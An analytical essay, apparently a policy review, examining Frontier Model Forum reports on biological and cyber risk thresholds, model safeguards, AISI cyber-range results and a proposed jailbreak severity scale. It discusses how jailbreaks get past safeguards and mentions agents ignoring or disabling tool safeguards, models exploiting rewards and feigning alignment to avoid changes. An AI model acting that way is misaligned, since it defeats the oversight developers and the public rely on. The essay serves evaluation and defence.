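
*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such estimates directly. It recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, carrying out the work and recovering from failure. A developer could then say where its model helps, instead of relying on one figure that combines quiz and laboratory results.

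### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Members' frameworks list general safeguards but do not identify which are best suited to biology. In its July 2025 taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum groups safeguards by function: limiting what the model can do, shaping its responses, monitoring its use, controlling access to it, and supporting defences elsewhere in society. For each safeguard, it describes an application to biology and the main limitations.

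The same biological knowledge can help people make medicines or weapons. Removing pathogen research from a model's training data may therefore also make the model worse at helping with vaccines. A developer could instead try to erase the knowledge after training, but others may be able to restore it with modest effort. Another option the Forum includes is "false learning", in which the developer trains the model on plausible but wrong instructions. These might thwart attackers but also mislead honest scientists.

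The Forum marks eight of the techniques as experimental or proposed. It says refusal training and automated monitoring are in common use, but it does not recommend any particular combination and says the list is not prescriptive. That is reasonable for a survey of methods whose effectiveness was still uncertain, but it gives developers a list of options without a minimum requirement.

The most useful part of the taxonomy covers safeguards outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, for example, and suppliers can check who their customers are. The Forum noted in 2025 that the law did not require DNA screening and that some companies did not do it. AI developers can share information about threats or help to improve the screening software. These defences still work if another company releases an equally capable model without safeguards. The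 laboratory trial also supports putting effort into them, since most novices failed at the physical work even with unfiltered models.

### Agents that operate biological tools

The earlier papers mostly deal with a person who asks a model for help. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) covers models that can also use specialised software to predict or design biological structures. Such software often requires expertise in both biology and computing, but an agent could choose the right program, prepare the data, run the analysis and interpret the result.

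The Forum expects two kinds of danger from agents. They may lower barriers by giving less skilled people access to existing tools, or raise the "ceiling of harm" by helping experts design something they could not otherwise make. The Forum also considers that an agent might carry out much of the work with little human involvement. The 2024 taxonomy had a category for automated processes, and the 2026 brief also explains why testing a model and a tool separately can miss what they can do together.

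*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how biosecurity researchers originally divided the risks: language models would help novices, and specialised biological models would help experts. Coding agents blur this division because they could modify biological models or build new ones. The Forum cites the paper and makes a similar point, that non-experts might use agents to assemble tools they previously could not. This weakens the case for the May 2025 brief's focus on people with little skill, since a novice with an agent may be able to do some of an expert's work.

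The brief also recommends that developers test whether an agent can complete a series of steps, reproduce a restricted tool from published research, or restore an ability that the tool's makers had removed. Monitoring should cover the agent's use of tools, code and data, because each message may look innocuous on its own. Safeguards built into biology software are unlikely to be enough, since an agent may ignore or disable them. For riskier work, the Forum suggests limits on access, additional authorisation, logs and human review.

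The evidence for these claims is still limited. Lee and colleagues found that agents could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which is far short of producing a weapon, and called for targeted tests of whether agents can use the tools for design. The Forum cites RAND's 2024 study for its claim that agents could ease the practical burden of an attack. According to Gupta and colleagues, that study tested models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. It therefore provides little evidence about whether today's agents could help.

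The Forum does not mention the laboratory trial it helped to fund. The trial found a wide gap between the information models can provide and what novices can do with it, though it did not test agents. Agents might narrow that gap for work done on a computer by doing the work themselves. They would not handle the cells unless someone connected them to an automated laboratory, a possibility the brief raises but does not try to measure.

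### Numbers, tests, actions and people

| Paper | Number | Named test | Required action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation taxonomy, December 2024 | None | Published tests in an appendix, with no recommendation | None | None |
| Reporting tiers, March 2025 | One example question per benchmark; 12 months as a possible delay before wider sharing of a vulnerability | None | General recommendations on what to disclose | None |
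| Thresholds, May 2025 | None for significant help | None; kinds of test for each ability | Further assessment or safeguards | None |
| Misuse mitigations, July 2025 | None | None | None; a list of options | None |
| Agents and tools, July 2026 | None | None | None; suggestions for testing and safeguards | None |

In May 2025, before the large studies existed, the Forum had good reason not to set a number for how much help counts as significant, but it has less reason now. It could at least ask members to state the smallest effect that would worry them, whom they would test, and how large a study they would need to detect that effect, as Amazon has partly done.

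The Forum's tiers don't specify who decides whether a result is too hazardous to publish. A developer can therefore make that decision in private, even though it may also want to withhold the result because it is embarrassing.

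## The 2026 report on cyber risk

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (13 February 2026) is the first report in the technical series to apply safety frameworks to a single danger. It covers thresholds, tests and safeguards together, while the general series had covered them separately.

### A skill that serves attack and defence

Almost any useful ability in cybersecurity can be used for both defense and attack, whereas safeguards in biology can at least concentrate on a few dangerous organisms. For example, if a model can find a serious flaw in the software that hospitals use to store patient records, a hospital's security team could use the model to fix the flaw and a ransomware gang could use it to break in, with both asking much the same question.

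The ability's value also changes over time. Once hospitals have installed the software maker's fix, knowing about the flaw is worth little. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a capability that looks advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. A threshold based on finding flaws could therefore overstate a model's danger after defenders have used similar models to find most of them.

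The Forum had already made the case for using AI in cyber defence in November 2024. Its issue brief *AI for Cyber Defense* describes how models could sort security alerts, analyse malicious software, and find and repair flaws. It cites a Google team whose AI agent had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a popular database program. The Forum considered it essential to develop such uses before malicious ones arose, although it noted that North Korean, Russian and Iranian groups were already using language models. It also wanted people to keep making the important decisions, because models miss some threats and raise false alarms.

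### The risks and the thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum says some frameworks distinguish deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards from a model's cyber abilities. Its report is mainly about misuse. For threat modelling, the Forum describes much the same method as in June 2025, and suggests historical attacks such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm as starting points.

The Forum draws two core thresholds from its members' frameworks. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out a complete attack without human intervention. Most members also treat the discovery of zero-days as a warning sign. Zero-days are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

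The table below condenses the thresholds that the Forum collected in January 2026. Microsoft and OpenAI also have a higher level, called "Critical".

| Company | What the model can do | Who carries out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give material help in discovering valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive operations |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Not specified |
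| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Not specified |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network; find and exploit critical zero-days before defenders can fix them; cause widespread damage through fraud | The model, in the first two cases |
| Microsoft ("High") | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Someone of low to medium skill |
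| OpenAI ("High") | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model |

The companies agree less than the Forum suggests. Only Amazon and Microsoft state how skilled the attacker is, and Amazon's attacker has some training. Only Meta and OpenAI clearly describe a whole attack that the model carries out alone. The Forum says its table shows only thresholds on which there is consensus, but no other company in the table has an equivalent of Meta's threshold for fraud.

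These differences could lead developers to treat the same model differently. For example, a model might be able to break into a small company's network if the software is out of date, but not if it is fully patched. Microsoft might rate this model High, because a person with little skill could use it to do a lot of damage. The model would not meet Meta's threshold for break-ins, which requires breaking into a network protected according to best practice. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is limited agreement on what "best practice" in security means, and that "significant" help is as ambiguous here as in biology.

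Meta's threshold for zero-days is the only one in the table that accounts for defenders, since the model has to exploit flaws before anyone can fix them. This is a sensible way to handle the skill's changing value, but it is hard to test because a developer would have to know how quickly other people were finding the same flaws.

The Forum also notes a gap in the frameworks, which generally do not discuss highly skilled and well-funded attackers, who may gain less from a model but could do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. Members also had not settled how to treat small amounts of help to very many novices, whose combined attacks might overwhelm defenders even if no single attack was remarkable.

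### The tests and their limits

The table below lists five kinds of test that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The limits shown for the first three come from the Forum, and those for the last two follow from how the methods work.

| Test | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | What a model knows about cybersecurity | The model may have seen the answers in training, and high scores no longer separate models |
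| Contained exercises, called "capture the flag" | Whether an agent can find and exploit a weakness in an isolated system | The evaluators state the goal, solutions may be online, and developers give models different tools |
| Simulated networks, called "cyber ranges" | Whether an agent can complete an attack with many steps | Often no defenders; the same differences in tools |
| Red-teaming by security experts | Unexpected behaviour that a fixed test would miss | Results depend on the experts and are hard to repeat |
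| Controlled trials | How much a model helps people | Slow, and small trials can miss a real effect |

Members do not all use the same tests. The Forum lists nine benchmarks that members cite in public documents. Cybench and SWE-bench Verified each appear in three companies' documents, and the other seven each appear in only one company's. SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary software engineering, so it is at best indirect evidence of a model's ability to carry out attacks.

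The methods are also a poor match for the first core threshold. Controlled trials with people are the most direct way to measure whether a model helps a novice, but of the 44 entries in the Frontier Model Forum's appendix of published cyber evaluations, only two include such a study, both from Meta. Most of the rest measure what a model knows or can do by itself. A developer could infer from these that a novice would benefit, but the biology trials showed that this inference can be badly wrong. It may be more reliable in cybersecurity, because an agent can do the work on a computer itself.

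As in biology, the Forum advises developers to combine several tests but cannot say which combination is enough. It names five abilities as strong indicators that a model has reached a core threshold: planning attacks, discovering zero-days, developing complex malware, gaining deeper access within a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. In each case the model should be significantly better than the available baseline. Planning attacks is a doubtful indicator, because one of the Forum's examples of it is gathering public information, which Microsoft places at its lowest level of risk.

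### Safeguards, and access for defenders

The safeguards in the report are largely the same as those in the Forum's paper on biology, and again the Forum does not recommend a particular combination. The report also describes releasing a model in stages, starting with vetted security professionals. It does not cover protection against jailbreaks, for which the Forum proposed a rating scale later that year.

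Filtering is harder in cybersecurity than in biology because the wording of a request reveals so little about whether it is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum says a filter may need to consider who is asking, what the target is and whether the answer would remove an important obstacle to an attack. For example, a question about a flaw in hospital software may be legitimate if it comes from the hospital.

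This makes access for trusted defenders more important than any other safeguard on the list. A developer gives vetted security workers capabilities that it withholds from the public. They might use these to rehearse an attack on a water treatment plant, for example, so that the operator can prevent a real one. The Forum acknowledges that applicants can forge credentials, trusted employees can turn against their organisation, and checking each person by hand is slow. It also notes that small organisations may fail the vetting and lose access to tools they need.

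Restricted access also works only until someone else releases a comparable model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might take longer to match the latest jumps. If they don't, a programme for trusted defenders gives those defenders a head start of perhaps half a year.

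Defenders may not be able to make full use of a head start. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks attackers can use AI more freely. One plausible reason is the human approval that the Forum recommended in 2024. A gang has little to lose if its agent breaks something, so it can skip the checks a hospital needs to make sure an automated repair will not shut down its records.

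Evidence from actual attacks is mixed. In September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using cheap open models, among other tools, but exploited only familiar weaknesses. That suggests AI had so far mainly made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, which is closer to the Forum's worry about many novices than the one about zero-days.

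### What models could do later in 2026

Some of the tests were no longer informative when the Forum published its report. According to The Decoder, every leading model had been able to fully solve AISI's basic tasks since at least February. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

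AISI also measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then far exceeded the trend. They completed the longest tasks in the set almost every time, so AISI could no longer measure their limit precisely.

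Simulated networks lasted somewhat longer. The results below are from those two publications and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026).

| Simulated network | Protection | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak; no defenders | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of the same model in 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak; no defenders | The first version of Mythos Preview failed; the newer one solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
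| Zero Energy | Stronger security controls and no planted route; no human defenders | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

The two versions of Mythos Preview show why it matters when a model is tested. The Forum says developers often test as close to release as possible, and a developer that had relied on tests of the earlier version would have missed a substantial improvement.

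Zero Energy is the strongest evidence because the models had to find their own way into a network that AISI had tried to protect. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, lacked recent security updates and had one important Windows protection turned off, and no one was watching for intruders. A bank with a competent security team would be a harder target, though many organisations are less well protected than Zero Energy.

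OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and in August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI then released Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold. The High rating was therefore no longer enough to distinguish one leading OpenAI model from the next. Astra's Critical rating sets it apart from Sol, but Critical is the top of the scale, so an even more dangerous successor would receive the same rating.

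An outside assessment makes the rating harder to interpret. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires a model to exploit zero-days in many hardened, critical systems, or to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and found several zero-days in widely used products. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

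The two conclusions may be compatible, since OpenAI used additional tests and "hardened" may mean less than "fully hardened". But the reader can't tell, because neither company's wording defines "hardened", and in February the Forum had found limited agreement on the security "best practice" that a definition could draw on. OpenAI was right to choose the higher rating while the evidence was unclear, since underrating Astra could have done more harm than overrating it.

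Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. Either score alone would have been misleading, since the first suggests that the model can exploit any flaw and the second suggests that it fails on most new ones. These results support the Forum's advice to combine several kinds of evidence, and also show how quickly a named test can go out of date.

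OpenAI released Astra despite its rating but strengthened the safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in twelve still succeeded. Whether that is good enough depends on who is making the requests and how many times they can try. The Forum's report sets no pass mark for safeguards either.

More realistic tests create new risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents acted against real people. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. The Forum had noted that simulated networks may be unrealistic, but it did not discuss the risk of making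 them more realistic.

### More detail, but few decisions

| | Cyber report, February 2026 | General technical reports, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | None for any threshold | An illustration of severe harm and rough testing times, but no pass mark |
| Named test | Nine benchmarks that members cite, with none recommended | Several benchmarks, as examples |
| Required action | Further assessment, safeguards or restrictions, depending on the company's framework | Much the same, with a pause or other restriction if the remaining risk is too high |
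| Person responsible | None | A designated decision-maker, whom each company chooses |

The cyber report is more specific about the danger than the general papers are. It lists six companies' thresholds, identifies the abilities the Forum considers most worrying and explains why each common test can mislead. But it is no more specific about what a company must do, and it is less specific about who decides. Even its firmer advice varies between versions. In the PDF, the Forum says companies "should" set out the steps of an attack, while on the web page it says they "often" do.

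The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page lists common approaches to thresholds among the group's aims. Agreeing on what "hardened" means would be a practical first step. AISI has shown this is possible by publishing which protections Zero Energy had and lacked. Members could draw up a similar list, state how often a model must defeat those protections to cross the threshold, and update the list as ordinary companies improve their security.

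## The papers on safeguards and on rating jailbreaks

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer must either make it safe enough to release or withhold it. *Frontier Mitigations*, a Frontier Model Forum technical report dated 30 June 2025, covers the safeguards that members use for this purpose or are still researching. It treats jailbreaks as one weakness among several, and the Forum did not suggest how to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. A year later, a dispute over that question led the US government to force a leading model off the market.

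### Five classes of safeguard

The Forum sorts safeguards into five classes, which it applied to biology the following month.

Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model. A developer can remove documents on weapons design from the training data, using keyword lists or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). It could also train a smaller model for a single purpose, such as medical diagnosis, so that the model never learns about weapons. Both methods also leave out useful knowledge, and the Forum points out that a model may still work out a dangerous answer from harmless sources and that users can supply what the developer removed. The Forum says developers currently rely more on safeguards they apply after deployment, which are easier to implement and assess.

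Behavioural alignment leaves the model's knowledge in place and trains it not to use that knowledge harmfully. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, then reward answers preferred by people or by another AI model following written principles. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples can undo this training. Models also learn to exploit the reward, for instance by giving long answers that score well but say little, and a model might pretend to share its developer's aims to avoid further changes. The Forum acknowledges that the field lacks reliable ways to measure whether alignment has worked, which is a serious gap because refusal training is among the most common safeguards.

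Detection systems monitor how people use the model, and the developer can then block an answer, end a session, refer the case to staff or, in severe cases, report it to the police. The Forum compares five methods.

| Method | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | A general language model judges whether a message is harmful | Easy to set up and adjust | Expensive and slow for large numbers of messages |
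| Trained classifier | A model trained for the task scores each message | Cheaper to run, and can stop an answer partway through | Takes longer to develop |
| Probe | A simple program looks for warning signs in the model's internal activity | Very cheap, and may catch a problem behind a harmless-looking answer | Usually needs retraining for each version of the model |
| Static analysis | Fixed rules search the output, for example for insecure code | Fast and consistent | Misses problems that depend on context |
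| Human review | Staff read what the automated systems flag | Better at ambiguous cases, at least for now | Slow, and intrudes on users' privacy |

With all of these methods, catching more attacks means more false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and its filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It blocks 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. A looser filter could reduce the false alarms to 1,000, but might then miss 20 dangerous requests a day instead of five.

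Access controls limit who can use a model and what the model can do. A developer might give verified vaccine researchers a version that discusses pathogens more freely, or require approval before an agent runs code. Limits on the model's permissions are particularly valuable because they still restrict the damage when refusals and filters fail. The last class, which the Forum calls supporting ecosystem mitigations, helps other people defend themselves, for example by monitoring wastewater for pathogens or finding flaws in the software of critical infrastructure.

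### Judging whether the safeguards suffice

The Frontier Model Forum says developers typically combine several safeguards, and it describes testing them separately and together. Testing them together matters because safeguards can fail on the same requests. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and a filter tested by itself also stops 90%. If their failures are unrelated, one dangerous request in 100 gets past both. But a request that gets past the model may be more likely to get past the filter too. If the filter stops only half of the requests that the model accepts, one in 20 gets through, and separate tests would not reveal the difference.

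The testers may be the developer's own staff, specialist firms, academics with privileged access, or members of the public who earn a reward for each flaw they report. The Forum warns that staff may share their organisation's blind spots. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the results are conservative. Developers may also keep measuring after release, since attackers develop new methods.

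Some developers and outside researchers have begun to use such results to estimate the remaining risk. They need to know how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards and how many attackers would make that effort. In an invented case, 100 gangs want to misuse a model. Seventy would give up within a day, 25 within a week, and five would keep trying for months. If getting through takes two weeks, only those five are a threat, but if someone then publishes a working jailbreak, all 100 become one. The developer can vary each assumption to see which affects the estimate most, and in this case it is the chance that a jailbreak becomes public.

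The Forum also describes written arguments, modelled on the safety cases of other industries, in which a developer links each claim about safety to its evidence and assumptions. Anthropic published one for Claude 4 that included the conditions the company had to maintain for the safeguards to keep working. This is the most useful practice in the report for outsiders, because they can challenge a particular assumption instead of accepting or rejecting the company's whole conclusion. The Forum says "some developers" are exploring the practice.

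A developer that follows all of this guidance will have a better estimate of the remaining risk, but the report, like the Forum's report on thresholds, gives no figure for how low that risk has to be. The Forum also excludes risk governance from the report, including the question of who makes the decision.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reportedly got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. The model identified software flaws and wrote code to exploit them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security professionals, recounts what followed. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it had to suspend access worldwide.

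Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could find and exploit the same flaws. It called the incident a borderline case of routine defensive work. The government worried that people could jailbreak a leading model into helping with attacks.

Both sides could have been right about the facts, since the safeguards may have failed without giving attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. The two sides had no agreed way to decide which of these facts mattered more. Anthropic's tests are relevant evidence, but the company chose them itself and had a lot of revenue at stake.

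Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified this result. The figure covers only that technique and is little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return and proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

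### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published a fuller draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale a few days later. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. The scale covers only cyber misuse.

Anthropic explained in the same post what Fable 5's filters should block. The scale depends on this explanation because the filters are designed to stop some harmless requests too.

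| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, or finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
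| Benign | Fixing known flaws, or analysing security logs | Allow, apart from some false alarms |

Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes to separate dangerous jailbreaks from those that gain the user very little, such as getting Fable 5 to perform a blocked scan of a public website.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain | Expert-level output, or a large gain in speed for experts, with severe consequences |
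| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack | Much skilled prompting and many attempts | Almost none |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

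Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, and ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. A jailbreak might therefore give expert hackers valuable new code but require so much skill with language models that few could use it. Capability gain falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the parts that work.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Adding scores suits such a scale because each additional point can stand for a multiplication of the danger, if the danger is roughly the product of what attackers gain, how widely the jailbreak works, how easily they can use it and how many can obtain it. For example, if one point tripled the danger,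 two would increase it ninefold.

On three of the axes, a zero therefore reduces the danger without eliminating it. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how public and easy to use it is.

Jailbreaks with the same total can need different responses. One that greatly helps experts but takes months to discover might receive the same total as a public one that helps them a little. The developer has time to repair the safeguards against the secret jailbreak, while attackers may already be using the public one.

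Raters can use judgement to raise the final level above the provisional one, but never to lower it. They might raise it because the output is especially dangerous, the weakness will take a long time to fix, or the jailbreak combines with other known ones in a way that makes both worse. This is a sensible protection against a company playing down an embarrassing failure. But scoring the axes, which comes first, also takes judgement, so a company could still reach a low level by deciding that the capability gain was small.

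### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two of the three scenarios, someone jailbreaks an imaginary AI model that month and gets it to find the flaw. No other tool or model can do this, so the attacker gains something entirely new and the jailbreak rates as severe. Judgement could raise the level further, because a novel, critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of Anthropic's examples of a dangerous output.

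In the remaining scenario, someone gets a present-day model to find Log4Shell. Every security scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in each case, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed. Log4Shell is still as dangerous as ever to any organisation still running the vulnerable software, but the jailbreak doesn't add to that danger.

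If Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 were right, the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal would have provided little or no capability gain and received a very low rating. The scale would have narrowed the dispute to whether other available models could do the same work, which a neutral laboratory could test.

The baseline moves because existing tools include rivals' AI models, and this can allow risk creep, as it does with capability thresholds. Comparing with current tools is still a reasonable way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a developer would also need a fixed baseline to decide whether attackers have become too capable overall.

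### The Forum's scale

Ferreira reported three criteria for the Forum's own scale of November 2026: capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. They closely match Anthropic's axes for capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. The Forum's scale probably developed from the draft, since Anthropic and its three named partners are all members. Discoverability has no counterpart among the reported criteria. Without it, a rating would not have to change whenever somebody posted a technique online, but companies would need another way to identify the jailbreaks that attackers already know.

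A scale from the Forum also has broader backing, since OpenAI and Meta are members but were not among the partners named for the draft. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an earlier attempt at a common measure, another system inspired by CVSS, the standard score for software flaws. It rates a jailbreak as more severe if it works on models from many companies. It is less clear how Anthropic would rate such a jailbreak. If the existing tools in the comparison include rival models unlocked by the same technique, the jailbreak could look harmless for each company because it also works on the other companies' models.

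### What happened with software flaws

CVSS has been in use for nearly two decades and scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber argues that it worked well as a common language but badly as a guide to what to fix first. The score measures how bad a flaw could be, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer is reachable from the internet. The article cites research showing that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone reduced risk no better than choosing at random. The US government has since stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for its agencies.

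Security teams now have a separate system that estimates the probability that a flaw will be attacked within the next 30 days. Using it, they can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work, according to the article. Anthropic's discoverability axis provides part of this missing information, but an attacker can know about a jailbreak and have no interest in it, so evidence of actual misuse would be more informative.

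The consequences also depend on where a company uses the model. A jailbreak might embarrass a shop if the model runs its customer-service chatbot, but the same jailbreak could let someone disrupt a factory if the model controls its machines. Anthropic's four axes do not include what the model is connected to. The developer often won't know this, so its customers would have to adjust the rating. The article predicts that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

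Resilient Cyber also argues that an independent body should own the scale, because AI companies would otherwise be rating failures of their own products. It favours OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation is not neutral, but AI companies would still have a conflict of interest in rating their own failures.

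The article argues for a scale on the grounds that jailbreaks will never disappear. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST proved that no finite set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt. Developers should therefore expect failures and plan for them. The proof does not show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, and a weakness that takes a skilled team a year to find is very different in practice from one that takes an afternoon.

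### Who hears about a jailbreak

A jailbreak can be rated only if the person who finds it can report it to someone. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that their programmes for CBRN risks required confidentiality agreements with no time limit. Google DeepMind and Meta, both represented in the Forum, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

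Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, though Anthropic does not pay for findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure Anthropic was under after the withdrawal, since its programme for CBRN risks, which are at least as serious, remained closed.

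They support the CJS scale and want similar scales for other dangers. They also ask for published scoring rules, a way to appeal to an independent expert and, eventually, a clearing house that would rate jailbreaks, alert every affected company and publish the findings after a fixed delay. Computer security has had a coordination centre of this kind since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, so he knows the problem first-hand but might also benefit if outside testers had a larger role.

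On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it secret, so a company can lower a jailbreak's rating by requiring the finder to keep it secret. Secrecy does reduce the immediate danger, but someone else may discover the same technique independently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them had found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in two of four leading models. With so many available, one finder's silence offers limited protection.

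The Forum has its own channel for sharing this information. Its members' March 2025 agreement explicitly covers jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing* page, and the Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of them. This exchange is probably the Forum's most practical contribution on jailbreaks, since a technique that works on one model often has to be blocked in others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel, which it could do without revealing any technique.

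### A minimum standard instead of a menu

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimum for the safeguards themselves. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards consists entirely of defences that leading developers already run in their products. The Forum also collected its members' practices, but it let each developer choose among them. Under FAR.AI's standard, a developer missing any one of the listed defences falls short, and it cannot easily argue that the defence is impractical when a competitor already uses it. But the standard cannot require anything better than current practice, even if current practice is inadequate.

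FAR.AI also measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. A dollar figure is easy to compare across companies, and developers can use it as the estimate of effort they need to calculate the remaining risk. But a model that withstands one set of tests can still fail against other attacks. Within a week, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a broad jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

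Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses a different test on more recent models, estimating the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 13% of the time against Astra and 44% against Neon. A developer could therefore gain more protection by blocking an account after two or three suspicious requests than by only improving its filter slightly.

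### The four questions

| | *Frontier Mitigations*, June 2025 | Anthropic's CJS draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | None for acceptable remaining risk | A summed score and five levels |
| Named test | None; kinds of test for safeguards | None; a comparison with the tools available at the time |
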